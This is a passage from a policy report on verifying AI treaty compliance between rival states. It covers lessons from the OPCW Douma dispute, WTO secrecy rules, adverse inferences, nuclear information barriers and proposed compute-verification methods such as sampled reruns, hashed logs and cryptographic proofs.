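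The objection about gas concentration is stronger. The samples contained chlorinated compounds that do not occur naturally, often at only a few parts per billion. al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*, an article generally critical of the OPCW's detractors, notes that the mission does not appear to have sampled other parts of Douma for comparison. The laboratories had blanks, but the investigators apparently had no samples showing what level was normal in the city. The pattern of results, including higher levels of some of these compounds near the cylinders, is therefore stronger evidence for chlorine than the low concentrations alone.

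Syria also objected to the team's authority, and no amount of evidence could have resolved that objection. Member states voted to create the team in June 2018, but Atieh complained that only 82 of the 193 had supported it. His government refused to recognise the team, then criticised it for relying on models and outside witnesses, which the team might have needed less if Syria had let it in.

This was the position of Bashar al-Assad's government, which fell in December 2024. The new government told the OPCW in March 2025 that it would cooperate and destroy any chemical weapons left in the country. That reverses Assad's refusal to deal with the investigators, but it does not mean the new government accepts the Douma finding. Air force records, if any survive, could now provide a better test of that finding than further chemical analysis would.

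### The inspectors who disagreed

In May 2019 a website critical of the official account published an internal OPCW document by Ian Henderson, a veteran inspector who had helped the mission in Syria. He had modelled the impacts with academics' help and concluded that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. But three outside experts consulted by the mission had concluded that falling cylinders could have caused the damage. The mission's final report described their work and did not mention Henderson's.

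Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, said the mission had left the document out because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was beyond the mission's authority, SABC News reported. This reason is not very convincing. The report included evidence that the cylinders had fallen from the air, which would also point to a culprit, since the government had the helicopters. The OPCW did arrange for the document to go to the later team, which could assign blame.

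The other quarrel was over an interim report in July 2018. In a leaked email, an investigator complained that managers had shortened the draft in a misleading way and overstated the evidence. The investigator objected to calling the cylinders the "likely" source of the gas and to describing the levels of chlorinated compounds as "high". Two weeks later, the team leader removed a sentence saying that those levels were very low. One colleague asked whether he was overruling the team. Another warned that readers on either side could misuse the sentence or its absence, and called the task "political wordsmithing".

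The final report addressed several of these complaints. It called the cylinders only a "possible" source and dropped the word "high", as al-bab points out. Outsiders could not see these changes until somebody leaked the drafts, and by then many people believed that the OPCW had suppressed the objections.

The dissenters' supporters made broader charges. A panel convened by the Courage Foundation, which campaigned for the dissenters, alleged in its *Analytical Points* (2019) that many inspectors had no part in the work after the visits to Syria. A former inspector said in a statement circulated by the United Nations (2020) that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened. He wanted science and engineering to settle the matter.

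The OPCW responded with an inquiry into the leak. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people and concluded that two former officials, Inspectors A and B, had broken confidentiality rules. They did not find enough evidence that either had sent the document to the website. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), Inspector A, who wrote the engineering document, had played a minor supporting role and had given confidential files to academics. Inspector B had never left the command post in Damascus and had agreed in writing to the interim report. Both had stopped working on the case before its last seven months, when the mission did most of its analysis. According to the Daily Herald, Arias called them "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

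The two men had indeed not seen the later evidence, but someone who has seen only part of the evidence can still find an error in it. An inquiry into breaches of confidentiality could not determine whether Henderson's modelling was right. The dissenters' supporters replied in Courage Foundation's *Additional background information regarding the OPCW FFM investigation* that the later work had left their scientific questions open. The remedies the OPCW announced, more confidentiality training and a review of its rules, might prevent another leak but would not give a dissenting inspector a better way to raise an objection.

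The treaty already offers a better method by letting inspectors attach "differing observations" to an inspection report. That rule may not strictly have covered the Douma mission, but the 2019 report could still have summarized Henderson's argument and the outside experts' answer to it. Syria and Russia would certainly have quoted the summary, but they quoted the leaked version anyway, without an answer to it, and also claimed there had been a cover-up.

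An AI inspectorate should let any member of an inspection team record a dissent before the report is final, and require the team to answer it in the same document. The dissent should state which evidence its author had seen. If the dissent contains secrets, the inspectorate could publish a short version and give the full one to the treaty's members.

### What would an AI laboratory test?

If State B's rival accused it of hiding a dangerous model, the obvious sample to test would be the model itself. In one respect, it would be easier to handle than a chemical, because every copy of a file is identical. State B could keep one copy while two laboratories tested others, and nobody could blame a disagreement on differences between their samples. Inspectors could seal the file with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. The hash would show that the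 laboratories had tested the file the inspectors collected, but not that State B had handed over the right one.

Controls would be harder to arrange. Each laboratory should receive the disputed model and two controls, one with a known ability and one without it, all under code names. Testers might recognise a well-known model from its style within minutes, so the inspectorate could make the controls from copies of State B's own model, training one to perform a harmless task and another to fail at it. If a laboratory missed the planted ability, its elicitation would be too weak to clear the disputed model.

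In State A's case, laboratories could carry out the partial reruns of its training. To test their proficiency, the inspectorate might give them records from several small runs and alter some of the records beforehand, for example by cutting the declared number of tokens by a tenth. As in the chemical tests, a laboratory that called an unaltered record false should fail, however many altered ones it caught. Other laboratories could examine chips and power meters from the site for signs of tampering.

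Their reports should cover only what they tested, such as whether a rerun reached the declared checkpoint. A separate panel should decide whether State A also trained another model elsewhere, and explain each step of its reasoning.

Giving laboratories copies of State B's model creates a risk that sharing chemical samples does not. Traces of VX on a warhead fragment are useless as a weapon, but a copy of the model is the whole model, so a theft from any one laboratory would be enough to obtain it. For the most dangerous models, the testers may have to travel to the computers that hold them and work through managed access, under agreed limits that protect State B's other secrets.

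## How can secret evidence be used in a dispute between states?

State A could probably settle much of its dispute by giving a court its training code and logs. The accusing state would have to see them too, because it cannot respond to evidence it has not read. But the two states compete in AI, and the code may contain the methods that put State A ahead. The accusing state may also have secrets to protect, such as an informant's name, and State A could hardly challenge the informant's account without knowing who gave it.

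International tribunals have mostly dealt with this conflict by letting a limited number of people read the evidence under strict conditions.

### Locked rooms in Washington and Brussels

The United States and the European Union argued at the WTO for more than fifteen years over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus. Some of the evidence, such as the prices each company had offered to airlines, would have been very useful to the other company. In July 2012 the panel in the Airbus case adopted detailed secrecy rules, which the WTO published with its report, *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*.

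The rules had two tiers of protection. A government could mark evidence as business confidential information if its release might harm the company it came from. The stricter tier, highly sensitive business information, covered evidence whose release might cause "exceptional harm", such as actual prices, sales campaigns, business plans and production costs. If the other side objected to a label, the panel decided whether it applied. The owner could then withdraw the evidence instead of accepting less protection.

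Each government listed the people who needed access. For the upper tier, it could name up to 30 officials and 20 outside advisers. The advisers could not be employees of an aircraft maker, a supplier or an airline, but they could be outside lawyers representing one. A lawyer hired by Boeing could therefore read Airbus's prices but could not tell Boeing what they were.

| Reader in the Airbus case | Confidential tier | Highly sensitive tier |
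|---|---|---|
| Approved American officials and outside advisers | Copies at a few secure offices | Airbus's secrets in a locked room at the EU's delegation in Washington, or at the WTO |
| Approved European officials and outside advisers | Copies at a few secure offices | Boeing's secrets in a locked room at the US mission in Brussels, or at the WTO |
| Employees of the rival manufacturer | Nothing | Nothing |
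| Other governments taking part, such as Brazil and China | Up to five people each, who could read the secrets in the parties' submissions and take handwritten notes | Nothing |

Visitors to the locked rooms signed a log and left their recording devices outside. They read the documents on computers without a network connection, or on sealed laptops that did not allow editing. They could take handwritten notes away. Printed copies were on coloured paper, and readers had to lock them in a safe or destroy them after each session. When the case ended, officials had to destroy the computers' hard drives.

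The panel could draw conclusions from the secrets but not reveal them in its report. In the WTO's published report on the Boeing case, asterisks or a label replace each secret, and the WTO panel put highly sensitive material in a separate appendix.

Redaction can remove what the other side needs. In May 2013 the United States gave the European Union an expert's report without its most sensitive calculations, then provided the full version 11 days late. The European Union complained that it could not comment properly on the report's conclusions without the missing calculations. The panel kept the report in evidence but gave the European Union another 14 days to respond. State A's rival would have the same complaint about a training log with the token counts blacked out.

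Tribunals have also refused to let the owner of a secret control the case. According to the WTO's index of its case law, an American copyright organisation offered arbitrators data on condition that its lawyer could check any public document before its release. The arbitrators thought this might include their own ruling, so they did not use the data. In a dispute over tobacco packaging, a panel had Ukraine hand over the datasets behind reports Ukraine relied on, so that Australia could test them. Ukraine also handed over some of the related computer code. An AI court could apply the same rule, under which State A's experts should be able to check the calculation behind any estimate of its computing that a rival wants the court to use.

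### What happens after a leak?

The aircraft rules made each government responsible for the people on its list. They also relied on lawyers' professional codes and the WTO's rules of conduct, but set no fine for a breach.

In 2013 the European Union alleged two breaches of confidentiality by the United States. The United States had emailed confidential answers without adequate security, which it called an accident. The panel noticed that its own rules did not define "secure" email, and took no further action. The more serious allegation concerned Chetan Sanghvi, an American expert who gained access to European secrets on 15 May and on 21 May signed a report discussing two secret exhibits. The European Union doubted that he could have written it in six days, and suspected that someone had shown him the exhibits earlier. The United States denied this and said he had started with the parts that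 were not secret. The panel accepted this. It may well have been right, but it had little evidence other than the accused government's word.

The chemical weapons treaty has a permanent body, the Confidentiality Commission, for disputes over breaches of confidentiality. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* explains that the treaty's annex on confidentiality protects information whose release could damage a member state or the treaty's own machinery. The OPCW's policy sorts confidential material into three levels. If a member state accuses another member state or the secretariat of a breach and they cannot resolve the dispute themselves, they can take it to the Commission. Its 20 members serve in a personal capacity and include diplomats, technicians and lawyers (OPCW, 2016). The member states appoint them for two years at a time (OPCW, 2018).

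Because the OPCW's secretariat may be the accused party, the Confidentiality Commission uses a separate institution in The Hague, the Permanent Court of Arbitration, as its registry under a 1998 agreement. In her *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024), Odette Melono, the OPCW's deputy head, said the commission's members were about to practise on an invented case, first by helping the two sides reach an agreement and then by arbitrating the dispute. She said they were well equipped to act "if called upon", which suggests that there have been few or no real cases.

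Such a commission could decide who was at fault, but the victim might get little from winning. Under the treaty's annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. Its Director-General can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. After the Douma leak, the OPCW's investigators could not establish who had given the document to the website.

### When a state refuses to disclose

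A government may withhold secret evidence because it considers even viewing in a locked room too risky. The tribunal can then draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against a party because it withheld evidence.

In *Canada – Aircraft*, Brazil complained that a Canadian government agency was subsidising sales of regional jets by offering cheap finance. The panel asked Canada for the terms of one deal. Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had not yet made out its case and that the panel's secrecy rules were too weak. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both arguments in 1999. Canada had itself proposed the secrecy rules, which the panel adopted with only one change, and it asked for the same rules again on appeal.

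The Appellate Body held that a panel may infer that withheld information would have hurt the side withholding it. It described this as a reasonable conclusion from the facts, not a punishment. But the panel had found Brazil's other evidence too weak to support the inference. The Appellate Body wrote that it might well have decided differently but let the panel's decision stand, so Brazil failed to prove its claim about the finance.

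The International Court of Justice had faced a similar problem fifty years earlier, when Britain accused Albania of knowing about the mines that damaged its warships. Britain could not search Albania for proof. The court held in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) that a victim in this position should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". It added that control over territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof, and that the inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt.

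The judges then relied on two sets of facts. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards passing ships, yet it did not protest when it learned that someone had mined its waters. The minelayers must also have passed within about 500 metres of the coast, and in a test on a moonless night, observers at an Albanian lookout post saw an unlit boat from farther away than that.

In the same case, the Court asked Britain for the naval orders behind the warships' voyage, and Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. They found the voyage lawful based on how the ships had behaved.

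Bosnia also failed to get the secret evidence it wanted when it accused Serbia of genocide. It sought the full minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which had directed the Yugoslav war effort. Belgrade had given the minutes to a criminal tribunal after two years of pressure, but asked it to keep parts of them from the public. Belgrade cited national security, but lawyers said it had openly admitted that it also wanted to protect its defence against Bosnia's claim, according to a press report reposted in Memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*.

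The International Court of Justice would not order Serbia to produce the minutes. Bosnia's representative said the Court had told his team that it already had enough evidence, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting article *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* Judge Al-Khasawneh dissented, arguing that the Court should have used its power to demand the minutes. In its judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), the Court held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but had not committed it.

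Canada, Britain and Serbia each avoided losing on the point that its secret documents might have clarified. Tribunals clearly have the power to draw adverse inferences when a government withholds evidence, but the government can reasonably hope that they will not do so. A treaty can strengthen this power. Under WTO rules for one type of subsidy case, a panel "should" draw adverse inferences when a party does not cooperate.

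### Should an AI court hold silence against State A?

If withholding logs could not lead to an adverse inference, State A would do best to release only the logs that help it. The threat of such an inference gives it a reason to disclose the rest. But an innocent state may also refuse, because the logs would reveal its methods or show an enemy how its data centre works.

A state's refusal to disclose evidence is a stronger sign of guilt when innocent states rarely refuse. As an invented example, suppose that in 100 cases like State A's, 20 states are guilty and 18 of those refuse. If 24 of the 80 innocent states also refuse, only 43 per cent of the states that refuse are guilty (18 out of 42). If the court then offers a secure procedure that innocent states trust, and only four of them still refuse, the guilty share rises to 82 per cent (18 out of 22). Courts should therefore set good secrecy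 rules before drawing conclusions from a refusal, because those rules give innocent states less reason to refuse.

A court should therefore offer State A a secure way to disclose its evidence, and warn it of the possible consequences of refusing, before drawing any inference from a refusal. Canada's case for withholding evidence was weak because it had been offered the protection it asked for. State A would have a much stronger case if the only available procedure let fifty of its rival's officials and advisers read its code.

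The inference judges draw from withheld evidence should also be limited to what that evidence would have shown. If meters recorded heavy use for ten days and State A withheld the logs for three of them, the judges could reasonably infer that the chips were training on those days too. If State B refused to hand over its model and the only other evidence was one former engineer's story, a finding against State B would be based almost entirely on inference.

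Rivals might also make weak accusations to obtain secrets. The WTO lets a panel request information before the accuser has made out its case, a rule Canada argued against unsuccessfully. The rule is sensible when the secret is the interest rate on a loan, but Canada's argument is stronger when the secret is training code. An AI court could request meter readings and chip records on fairly slight evidence, but require a stronger case before requesting code.

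If the treaty made refusing to cooperate a breach in itself, as in Iran's case, the judges could rule against State A without inferring that it trained an illegal model.

### Do trade agreements protect source code from inspectors?

Some trade agreements limit governments' power to demand source code, the human-readable form of a program. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, bars governments from requiring access to a foreign company's source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a similar ban, but it covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure.

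These clauses would seldom stop an AI inspection. They protect foreign companies, so State A could still order its own developer to disclose its code. They also concern access to a market, whereas inspectors would be asking about a training run. Logs and training data probably don't count as source code. The North American agreement also lets a regulator or court obtain code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination", with safeguards against disclosure. This exception would probably cover a dispute over one run.

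The exception fits less well with the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which developers would hand over code before every large run, whether or not anyone suspected them. The exception also refers to a member country's own regulators and courts, not to an international inspectorate. A government could probably rely instead on the agreement's broad exception for security measures. But a foreign developer could ask its own government to object, and the resulting dispute might delay an urgent inspection. The AI treaty should state that its inspection duties take priority over such clauses between its members.

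### Secrets that nobody can take back

Secrets would be harder to protect in an AI dispute than they were under the aircraft rules. Information about an airliner's price becomes much less useful to a competitor within a few years, and the lawyers who read it did not build airliners. A valuable training method might fit on a page of handwritten notes, and a good engineer could remember it without notes. Only people who understand AI development can judge whether State A's code matches its declaration, and many of them will want to work for a developer afterwards.

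The WTO's duty of secrecy has no time limit, but it depends on people not using what they have learned. An engineer who has seen which of State A's experiments failed could quietly avoid repeating them elsewhere. The rival government may also want the method for its own military, so the officials on its approved list would face pressure to share it.

State A would have trouble proving a leak. If its rival's models improved six months later, the rival could say its own researchers had found the same method, and it might be telling the truth. Even if State A won, no payment or apology would restore its lead. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal, and argue that the danger from AI justifies accepting it. A government less worried about that danger may not agree.

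Tighter rules would reduce the risk. The court could choose a few engineers from countries without leading AI developers, have them read the code at State A's own site, and bar them from working for any developer for several years. It could also ask for less information, since experts checking State A's declared total need the number of active parameters, the number of tokens and the number format, but not the recipe for the training data. Rerunning part of the training does require the code and the data, and State A might insist on equipment that reports only whether the results match.

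## Can a measurement be checked without revealing the secret behind it?

Nuclear scientists have worked since the 1990s on equipment that reports only an agreed result and hides the data behind it. They wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that a sealed container held a warhead, or plutonium from one, before a government gave it up. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector outside the container can identify it. But the same reading shows the exact mix of isotopes (slightly different forms of plutonium), which governments may keep secret. A neutron image would show even more, including the weapon's shape. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers to help other countries build a bomb, so they could not show a design to international inspectors.

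### A green light or a red one

The usual solution is an information barrier, which processes secret data and releases only the result the parties agreed to share. In a simple one, a detector records the radiation, a processor compares it with an agreed threshold, and a display shows a green or red light. Suppose the threshold is ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, a ratio that weapons-grade plutonium exceeds. If the true ratio is 15, the processor calculates that from the full gamma-ray reading, but the inspectors see only a green light.

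The host must be sure that the box does not leak the reading, for example through a hidden transmitter. The inspectors must be sure that the green light depends on the plutonium and not on a switch the host has installed. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, call the first check certification and the second authentication. Doing both is hard because the host will probably store the box between inspections, which gives the host time to tamper with it, and will not want inspectors to take the box apart after it has measured a secret.

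The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a system of this kind from 1996 to 2002, in the Trilateral Initiative. According to Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, they first looked for an instrument that could not detect anything secret, found none, and chose information barriers instead. Their equipment would check that a container held plutonium, that the plutonium was weapons-grade, and that there was more than an agreed amount of it. They decided not to check whether it had come from a warhead, which would have raised far greater security concerns.

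Their working group reported in 2002, somewhat optimistically, that no technical problem stood in the way of inspections. Thomas Shea, who had run the IAEA's office for the project, told a seminar in 2014 that authentication had remained unresolved, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). No inspection tested the working group's claim, because the Bush and Putin administrations chose to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea put it. Scientists kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

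Britain and Norway tried to build a measuring device that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could both trust. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a battery-powered device, made from ordinary commercial components, that checks the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The team tested it in 2012 on plutonium samples at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and then improved its accuracy. They also wrote the software in two kinds of programming language to see which version would be easier to authenticate. By 2015 the device worked in a laboratory, but the team was still studying how to interpret its result for an unknown object in a working weapons facility.

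An exercise in December 2010 showed that inspectors' trust in a measurement depends heavily on what they know about the site and the object being measured. Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, whose staff had been told to put security first. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how they had made the warhead container. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether their seals and detector would work on it or whether the host could fake the measurement, so they would have learned very little from a positive result. The two governments concluded that the parties should agree on detailed procedures well before any visit.

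### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which no instrument records the secret. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

The inspectors start with a reference warhead that they believe is genuine, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile, and want to know whether a second warhead is identical. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead into a row of detectors, which form countable bubbles when neutrons interact with them. The pattern of bubbles would normally be an image of the weapon. To hide this image, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with as many bubbles as a genuine warhead would prevent from forming there. The invented numbers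 below are for a beam that would produce 1,200 bubbles in each detector if nothing blocked it.

| Detector | Preloaded bubbles | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 650 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 550 | 650 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,050 |

A genuine warhead brings every detector to a count of about 1,200, with some random variation. The inspectors could have predicted that result before the test, so they learn nothing about the design from it. The fake leaves one detector well above that count and another well below it.

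The host could cheat by preparing a preload that matches the fake, so the inspectors decide at random, at the last minute, which preloaded set goes with which warhead. A host with one honest set and one dishonest set has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in the first round, and about a 3 per cent chance of escaping it five rounds in a row.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel hidden under a hood. An identical arrangement of cubes gave a flat reading. The detectors clearly exposed three fakes, in which the team had swapped the two sides, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was less clear for the fourth fake, in which aluminium replaced one steel cube. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large in about one in 77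 tests of a genuine object, and the team recommended repeating the test or using a stricter criterion for such cases. The experiment tested only the principle of the method, since it used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the original proposal and found two serious problems. The method shows only that objects are the same, so without a reference warhead known to be genuine, the host could present a row of identical empty containers and pass every time. The secrecy also depends on the test going well. A slight misalignment would leave traces of the weapon's edges in the reading, and if the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspectors would see the entire preload.

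### Four methods for AI

State A's training code and data have to stay secret for much the same reason as a warhead design, but they are digital files, so computers can compare them exactly. Researchers have proposed four main ways to check them.

| Method | What it can show | What the other side may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | How many chips a site has and how they connect to each other | Whatever inspectors see on the way, such as the site's layout and capacity |
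| Sampled reruns | That the declared code and data produce the recorded result | Only the agreed answer if the rerun computer is secure, and possibly the code and data if it is not |
| Signing by a secure area of the chip | That a particular chip ran a particular program | The signed statement, or much more if someone breaks the chip's protection |
| Cryptographic proof | That a stated calculation gave a stated result | In principle, nothing beyond the claim |

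Managed access is the most mature approach. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The main drawbacks are the staff required and the disruption. Inspectors cannot see what a chip is calculating, but they could limit what it can do. For example, without seeing any code, they could leave fast connections within a group of 128 chips and allow only a slow one to the outside. The group could still answer customers' questions but would be of little use in a large training run spread across many groups.

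Reruns give more direct evidence about a declared run, and random sampling limits the computation they require. Rerunning 1 per cent of State A's declared training would take 64 H100 chips between four and five days at 40 per cent utilisation. If three entries in ten were false, ten random checks would find at least one of them 97 per cent of the time. If only one entry in a hundred was false, the rival would need about 300 checks to be 95 per cent sure of finding one.

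Neither side must be able to use the rerun computer to steal or falsify anything, a requirement that Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order" in 2024. Engineers have since started building parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing. At the test site, a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Both companies have an interest in presenting the field as promising, and their racks hold far fewer chips than State A's 4,096.

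The third method relies on a protected area inside the chip, which holds a secret key and uses it to sign a record of what the chip ran. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, and some versions are already common in commercial chips. The main expense would be replacing chips that are not secure enough. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false records.

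A cryptographic proof would avoid most of these worries, because the rival could rely on the mathematics even if State A controlled every machine. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writes that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true for small calculations, but proofs of large ones still take too long to be practical. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the time at hundreds of seconds for one query to a model with billions of parameters. As a rough illustration, suppose a proof took 100 seconds for every 1,000 tokens. Proving State A's 8 trillion tokens would then take one machine about 25,000 years, or 4,096 machines about six years, for a run that lasted ten days. Proving training would probably take even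 longer, since training requires about three times as many operations per token as answering a query.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that requires less computation. The operator first commits to a record of all the model's intermediate calculations, then reveals a few of them, chosen at random. The check relies on different models producing different records, so it gives statistical evidence rather than a full proof. It covers a model's answers to queries but not its training. There may be limits to how much the computation needed for a full proof can be reduced. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites mathematical results showing that, for some calculations that rely on an outside source of answers, no short and reliable check is possible, even without a secrecy requirement.

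Confidential testing of finished models has made more practical progress, which would help in State B's case. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers, who say that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". State B's rival could use such a method to keep its test questions secret. State B would also want protection against the testers copying its model.

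### A disputed log, step by step

The most detailed design for rival governments comes from *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper follows a single customer request through the system, but a training log could take the same route. Suppose State A's rival claims that someone edited the fifth day's log.

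1. During the run, devices on the cables into and out of each group of servers turn the traffic into hashes, which would expose any later alteration. Both governments store the hashes, but only State A keeps the data.
2. State A lists what each batch of hashes represents, such as a hundred steps of the declared training.
3. When the dispute begins, the rival selects some batches at random from the fifth day and sends its selection over a one-way link to a sealed room at State A's site.
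4. State A supplies the original data for those batches. Two computers, one trusted by each government, recalculate the hashes.
5. Each computer has the declared work run again and compares the result with the record.
6. If both computers reach the same verdict, it leaves the room through State A's equipment, which can change the timing so that the rival's computer cannot hide a message in it. The rival's computer checks that State A has not altered the verdict.

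If State A edited the log after the run, its data will not match the hashes in step 4. If its software recorded false figures from the start, the hashes will match, but the rerun in step 5 should produce different figures. If the two computers disagree, no verdict is released.

A mismatch in the rerun would not settle the case, since a software fault or a cosmic ray can also change a result. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on an investigation to determine whether error or malice caused the problem, but does not specify its design. An expert body would still have plenty to do, and it would need the monitoring devices in place before the run.

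Cankaya expects governments to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet built all of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar recording device, whose design is also schematic.

### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

A barrier checks only what the parties have set it to check. Glaser and colleagues note that once a host knows the thresholds, it also knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass. In State A's case, a box could correctly show that the declared run took less than 10²⁴ FLOP while the governments still disagreed about whether the failed attempt counted. A human inspector might notice something else that looked wrong, but a box with a green light would not show it. The parties should therefore keep the right to agree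 on new checks and apply them to old records.

None of the four methods can show that State A has no other chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company that owned them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known firms, but between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. State A's disputed run used only 4,096. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could still monitor known chips if the compute threshold fell a long way, but that searching for hidden ones would become impractical sooner. Even a perfect proof about the declared data centre would then give limited assurance that State A was not using chips elsewhere.

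The two governments also have to trust the equipment. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* says that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design in decades of talks, although each was willing to trust its own. Cankaya's design therefore gives each side its own computer and compares their answers. The only parts both governments must trust are simple ones without computing logic, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal. This seems more promising than a jointly trusted chip, but it relies much more on guards, cables and locked rooms, which can be awkward, as the British and Norwegian exercise showed.

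### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes the broader objection that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. A government that fears spying will limit the data it provides, so its rival becomes less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand stricter checks, which make the first government more afraid of spying. Better AI makes this worse, because the software that finds a forbidden run can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless, including data that the rival stored years earlier.

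Ben Harack was more hopeful in Lawfare in April 2026, four months before Daley's article. He wrote that a state can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to a rival while revealing nothing else, so the two countries could verify a treaty "without having to spill their secrets". Cankaya tries to meet the same standard with a design that keeps even encrypted data inside the site.

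Harack's argument works well for a single answer, and Daley accepts that a zero-knowledge method can limit what its own messages reveal. Daley is mostly concerned about what many answers reveal together. Suppose a monitor told the rival each evening only whether State A had trained a large model that day. One answer would be harmless, but a year of them would show when the developer's biggest projects ran, and the rival could compare those dates with power use, hiring and product launches. Quarterly reports would reveal much less, but a cheating state might finish its model before the rival heard anything.

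Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government, and that the research so far has measured leaks in only six narrow tasks. An expert body could extend that work before a treaty takes effect by giving a team of analysts a year of simulated answers and seeing how much of State A's programme they can reconstruct. The negotiators would still have to decide how much of the programme State A could safely reveal.

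## Where can independent AI experts be found?

Even with the best information barrier, people must investigate when a result looks wrong, and neither government would want those people to come from the other side. Few specialists can do this work, and most of them depend on an AI developer or on a government with a stake in the outcome.

### How many people could do the work?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They began by counting the people credited on one model from each of six companies.

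| Company | Model | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 |
| Meta | Llama 3 | 559 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 470 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 177 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 168 |
| Total | | 2,708 |

They found no comparable lists for Anthropic and xAI, so they raised the total to allow for those companies and others. Nearly half of the 5,000 is therefore based on their judgement.

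All six companies are American or Chinese. In a dispute between those two countries, nobody on the lists would look independent while still working for one of these companies. The estimate leaves out people who might be more acceptable, such as academics, staff of government AI institutes and members of evaluation groups like METR. State B's case would also need biologists, few of whom work for AI companies.

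The number of AI experts depends on how broadly the term is defined. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a huge computing budget. Checking a training run takes less skill than developing a leading model, so an engineer who could not have designed State A's model may still notice inconsistencies in its training log.

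Consulting firms are another possible source. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a central estimate of 1,121 machine-learning researchers in 403 firms with about 3.3 million employees, with an 80 per cent range from 252 to 3,165. The estimate is based on LinkedIn profiles, and in tests the method wrongly accepted about 7 per cent of unqualified people. Across 3.3 million employees, that error rate would produce about 240,000 false matches, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the paper's statistical model corrects for it.

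The practical trial is better evidence. Eight firms spent three days adding a method for making a model forget data to an existing program. Three scored above 90 per cent, and two more did well enough for a conditional recommendation. The firms had applied to take part, so they were probably better than average. A treaty organisation could run a similar trial in which candidate firms reconstruct a small training run from its records. The organisation would also have to ask each firm which AI developers were its clients.

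### Ties that could influence an expert

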